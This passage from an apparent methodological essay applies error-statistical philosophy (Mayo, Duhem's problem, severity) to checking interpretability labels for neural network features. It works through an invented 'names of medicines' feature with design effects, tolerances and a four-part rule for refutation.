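Mayo (2013), in *The error-statistical philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, mostly approves of this approach but asks how Gelman and Shalizi ruled out other causes of the misfit. A small p-value is evidence of a flaw somewhere in the model, but not evidence for the particular repair the researcher has in mind. Mayo calls inferring the repair from the flaw a fallacy, which Aris Spanos has named "error fixing". For example, economists use the Durbin–Watson test to look for dependence between successive errors. If the test rejects independence, they may adopt a model in which each error depends on the one before.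 But this is only one of many kinds of dependence, and the test had little chance of detecting the others.

Mayo also recommends listing all of a model's assumptions before testing any, and testing them in a sensible order. Dependence between observations can make data fail a test for a normal distribution, so someone who runs that test first may replace the wrong assumption. Dependence between tokens can also make a correct activity rate look wrong, so researchers should estimate that dependence before they test the rate.

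### Who has to prove what

One proposed solution to Duhem's problem assigns blame by Bayes' rule. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, examines a well-known version by Jon Dorling, about a prediction of the moon's motion that turned out wrong. Let H be the Newtonian theory behind the prediction, and let A be the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction is too weak to matter. Dorling gives H a prior probability of 0.9 and A a prior probability of 0.6. H and A together rule out the observed result. If A is true and H is false, the result has some tiny probability ε, and if A is false, it has probability 50ε whether or not H is true. The probability of the result is then

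0.6 × 0.1 × ε + 0.4 × 50ε = 20.06ε

and the posterior probabilities are

P(A | result) = 0.06/20.06 ≈ 0.003

P(H | result) = 0.9 × 0.4 × 50/20.06 ≈ 0.897

The calculation assigns nearly all the blame to the auxiliary assumption A. But Mayo points out that swapping the numbers for H and A reverses the result. A researcher who favors a circuit could therefore blame the noise distribution for every failed check, and a critic could blame the circuit, without either making an error in probability.

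Mayo holds that blaming an auxiliary assumption requires positive evidence against it, from a test that doesn't depend on how much anyone believes the main hypothesis. This requirement seems right for neural networks, where such tests are usually easy to run. For example, a researcher who thinks a check failed because tokens are correlated can measure the correlation.

In *How about bust?*, Larry Laudan agrees with much of Mayo's approach but warns that it may solve a different problem from Duhem's. Wheeler, in *Error Statistics and Duhem's Problem*, writes that nobody has a well-developed solution to Duhem's problem. Separate tests can't cover an assumption that nobody has noticed, but they do narrow down which assumptions could be wrong, and that may be all a researcher needs to choose the next experiment.

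Mayo's related requirement, severity, applies to checks that an explanation passes. Passing a check supports a claim only if the check would probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) develops severity into a general standard for interpreting statistical tests. Severity is similar to statistical power, but researchers calculate power before they see the data, using a fixed cutoff for rejection, while they calculate severity from the observed result.

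### Four types of failure

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which interpretability results go wrong. The remedies in the table are partly theirs.

| Type | What goes wrong | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the random seed, the sample or the settings, or the researcher ran many tests without a correction | Repeat on fresh data, correct for the number of tests |
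| Misspecification | Even the best admissible explanation fits poorly | Change the auxiliary assumptions or allow other explanations |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Add interventions, or restrict the admissible explanations |
| Mismatch | The measured quantity isn't what the claim is about | Measure the right quantity or weaken the claim |

A single result can combine several of these problems. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights and tested many components of its activations for a correlation with sentiment. They deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, so some correlations were nominally significant, which is estimation error. Taking those correlations as evidence that the network *computes* sentiment would add a mismatch, because a correlation shows at most that the information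 is present.

Estimation error and misspecification can make a check fail, while non-identifiability lets wrong explanations pass. If there is a mismatch, neither a pass nor a failure bears on the claim, so it is worth looking for one before doing any statistics.

Misspecification is the type of failure that leaves open Duhem's question of which assumption is wrong. An explanation model can be misspecified because the explanation is false, or because it combines a correct explanation with the wrong noise model.

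### Varying the auxiliary assumptions

To separate these two cases, the researcher can keep the explanation fixed and change everything else. The rest of the procedure uses an invented example, a feature labeled "names of medicines" whose scope is English pages from health websites. The feature is supposed to be active on 90 percent of tokens in names of medicines and on 1 percent of other tokens. Both rates are part of the explanation, whereas the researcher filled in the rates for the contract feature.

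The auxiliary assumptions include the correlation between tokens on the same page, the accuracy of the language model that marks which tokens belong to names of medicines, and the threshold above which the feature counts as active. Physicists call such quantities nuisance parameters, because they affect the data but nobody wants to measure them for their own sake. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, describe two ways to handle them. Write e for the explanation, ν for the nuisance parameters and y for the data. Marginalization averages over ν, weighted by a prior:

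L_marg(y | e) = ∫ p(ν | e) p(y | e, ν) dν

Profiling uses whichever value of ν fits the data best:

L_prof(y | e) = max over ν of p(y | e, ν)

Profiling never penalizes an explanation for a badly chosen auxiliary assumption, so it is well suited to determining whether the explanation itself is wrong. In a predictive check, the researcher can do something similar by computing the p-value for each reasonable value of ν and reporting the largest. If even the largest is small, the explanation fits the data poorly under every auxiliary assumption in that range.

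The conclusion depends on the range of values the researcher allows. A researcher who allows any amount of correlation between tokens can make almost any discrepancy look like chance. The researcher should therefore set the range before the check, using separate evidence such as the correlation in the development data. Dax and colleagues also warn that nuisance parameters can't always describe what is wrong with a simulation, and that doing so may take a very large number of them. A discrepancy that remains after every listed change could still be due to an assumption that isn't on the list.

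### Planting a known mechanism

Researchers can also test the check itself by building a case in which they know the right answer and seeing whether the check passes a correct explanation and fails a wrong one. The hand-coded circuits in the tests by Shi and colleagues and the toy network with two pathways are examples. In the toy network, a check without interventions passes an explanation that uses only one of the two pathways, so passing that check is not good evidence for the explanation.

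For the medicine feature, the option that takes the least work is to plant activity rates in artificial data. Suppose the researcher plans to use 100,000 held-out tokens, including 1,000 in names of medicines, and estimates that correlation within pages gives both the medicine tokens and the rest a design effect of 20. The table gives the approximate probability that a two-sided 5 percent check rejects the label. The artificial data in every row have the estimated correlation.

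| Planted rate | Tokens in the replicates | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| As the label claims, for either group | independent | 66% |
| As the label claims, for either group | correlated | 5% |
| 85 percent of medicine names, not 90 | correlated | 26% |
| 80 percent of medicine names, not 90 | correlated | 62% |
| 1.5 percent of other tokens, not 1 | correlated | 90% |
| 2 percent of other tokens, not 1 | correlated | over 99.9% |

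The top row shows that a check with independent tokens would usually reject a true label, so the researcher has to repair the check before using it. The repaired check is good at detecting excess activity on other tokens but often misses a modest shortfall on medicine names. If the real rate on medicine names were 85 percent, the label would still pass about three times out of four. A pass would therefore be weak evidence against a shortfall of that size, which is better to know before the result comes in.

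Planted mechanisms are usually simpler than learned ones, so a check that fails on a planted mechanism is unlikely to do better on a learned one, and even a check that works on planted mechanisms may miss faults in a trained network.

### A rule for refutation

The following rule is a synthesis, and no single source states it. A discrepancy refutes an explanation if

1. it concerns something that the explanation asserts within its declared scope,
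2. it exceeds the tolerance,
3. it survives reasonable changes to the auxiliary assumptions, and
4. it recurs on fresh data.

The requirement about scope excludes mismatches in behavior the explanation doesn't claim to cover, and failures that concern only what the researcher added. The tolerance is needed because, as Gelman and Shalizi point out, we already know the model is false. The requirement about auxiliary assumptions is a practical response to Duhem's argument that a failed prediction doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it is wrong.

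The recurrence requirement comes from Mayo, who follows Karl Popper in holding that a genuine anomaly must be a reproducible effect. Low probability isn't enough, because any outcome is improbable when described in enough detail. If tokens are independent and the medicine label is exactly right, every sequence of active and inactive tokens among 1,000 medicine names has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁵, yet one of those sequences has to occur. Repeating the check on fresh data also guards against being misled by a statistic chosen because it looked odd in the first sample.

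A discrepancy that doesn't meet all four conditions can still be useful. If it disappears when the researcher changes an auxiliary assumption, the researcher can't tell whether the explanation or the assumption is wrong until separate evidence shows which version of the assumption is true. If it is real but within the tolerance, the researcher can keep the explanation and report the size of the error with it.

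### Protecting a favorite

One objection is that the rule makes it too easy to protect an explanation that fails. Its author can declare that the failures were outside the explanation's scope, loosen the tolerance, or blame an auxiliary assumption.

The choice of inputs alone can hide a serious fault. Suppose the medicine feature is active on 86 percent of tokens in medicine names and 2 percent of other tokens. When 1 percent of all tokens belong to medicine names, only 30 percent of the tokens that activate the feature do, whereas the label predicts 48 percent. On a test set in which half of the tokens belong to medicine names, the actual share is 98 percent and the predicted share is 99 percent, so the discrepancy almost disappears even though the feature hasn't changed.

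The rule can handle changes made after a failure if the author declares the scope, including the mix of inputs, before the check. Narrowing the scope afterward creates a new explanation, which needs new held-out data, and the old explanation's failure stays on record. Anyone who planned to use the feature on all health websites can then see that the label doesn't cover that use.

Narrowing the scope also has a drawback that authors may overlook, because removing queries can let rival explanations back in but never rules any out, as Méloux and colleagues point out. For instance, "names of medicines" and "names of chemicals" might pick out nearly the same tokens in package leaflets, so a check limited to leaflets could hardly distinguish the two labels.

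A distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos helps to judge such changes. As Gelman and Shalizi describe it, scientists can develop auxiliary assumptions progressively or add them ad hoc to save a theory from the data. Proposing Neptune was progressive because astronomers could look for the planet. Restricting a label to the pages on which it happened to work is ad hoc because it predicts nothing new.

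The objection is still partly right. The rule lets an author declare a tiny scope or a generous tolerance at the outset, and a vague explanation may never meet the conditions for refutation. Failing to refute an explanation is therefore only weak evidence for it. Passing a check is evidence only against the faults that the check would probably have exposed, so researchers should publish the results for planted mechanisms alongside those for real ones.

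### The medicine feature

Before running the check, the researcher sets two tolerances based on the feature's intended use, which is to find passages that mention medicines. The feature's activation rate on medicine names can differ from the prediction by up to five percentage points. The share of active tokens that belong to medicine names can fall up to ten points below the predicted 48 percent. A five-point tolerance for the activation rate on other tokens would be too loose to be useful, since it would accept a rate of 6 percent where the label predicts 1 percent.

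For n tokens, a predicted rate p, an observed count k and a design effect D, the standardized discrepancy is

z = (k − np) / √(D · np(1 − p))

| | Medicine names | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tokens | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Predicted active | 900 | 990 |
| Observed active | 860 | 1,980 |
| z with independent tokens | −4.2 | 31.6 |
| z with a design effect of 20 | −0.9 | 7.1 |

If we assume the tokens are independent, both rates appear to be refuted. If we use the measured correlation instead, chance could easily produce the shortfall on medicine names. The shortfall is also only four points, within the tolerance, so it doesn't count against the label.

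The data don't establish the rate of 90 percent either. The 90 percent interval for the discrepancy runs from about −12 to +4 points, so a test whose null hypothesis is that the error is too large would be inconclusive. A severity calculation leads to a similar conclusion. The probability of a count below 860 would be about 0.86 if the true rate were 80 percent, but only 0.58 if it were 85 percent. The data are therefore fair evidence that the rate exceeds 80 percent, but hardly any evidence that it exceeds 85 percent.

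The label itself gives a rate of 1 percent for other tokens, but the real rate is twice as high. Medicine names account for 860 of the 2,840 active tokens, or 30 percent. With a design effect of 20, the 90 percent interval for this share is roughly 26 to 34 percent, which is entirely below the lowest acceptable value of 38 percent.

The researcher then varies the auxiliary assumptions:

- **Correlation.** The development data are compatible with design effects from 10 to 40. At 40, z is still 5.0 and the interval for the share reaches only 36 percent. The design effect would have to be about 260 to bring z below 1.96.
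- **Marking of medicine names.** If the language model had missed many names, some of the excess would be its own error. About half of the 1,980 active tokens would have to be missed names to bring the rate down to 1 percent. A person rereads 200 of them and finds 12.
- **Threshold.** A higher threshold reduces the active tokens to 610 among medicine names and 1,090 among the others. The rate on other tokens is now close to 1 percent, but the rate on medicine names has fallen to 61 percent, far outside its tolerance.

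On a fresh sample of the same size, the feature is active on 870 medicine-name tokens and 2,070 others. Medicine names again make up 30 percent of the total. The discrepancy meets all four conditions, so it refutes the label.

Of the 200 tokens that the person reread, 12 belonged to names of missed medicines, 116 to names of other chemicals, such as solvents and pesticides, and 72 to neither. If the rest are similar, about three quarters of the feature's active tokens are in names of chemicals, including medicines. "Names of chemicals" is therefore a reasonable new label, but adopting it now would be error fixing, because the label came from these same tokens and others may fit them equally well. For example, names of chemicals are often long, rare words, which a language model usually splits into many tokens, and the feature might respond to any such word.

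The next check needs inputs for which the two labels predict different activity. "Salt" and "iron" are short, common names of chemicals. Latin plant names are long and rare but don't refer to chemicals. The new label predicts activity on the short names and almost none on the Latin ones, and the rival predicts the reverse.

The researcher also has to mark every chemical name in the documents already used, estimate the new rates from them, and write down the rates and tolerances before collecting new pages. If the new rate is 85 percent and the tolerance is again five points, a test that accepts a correct rate 95 percent of the time needs about 660 independent tokens from chemical names. A design effect of 20 raises that to about 13,000 tokens, so taking one token from each of 660 unrelated pages would be less work.
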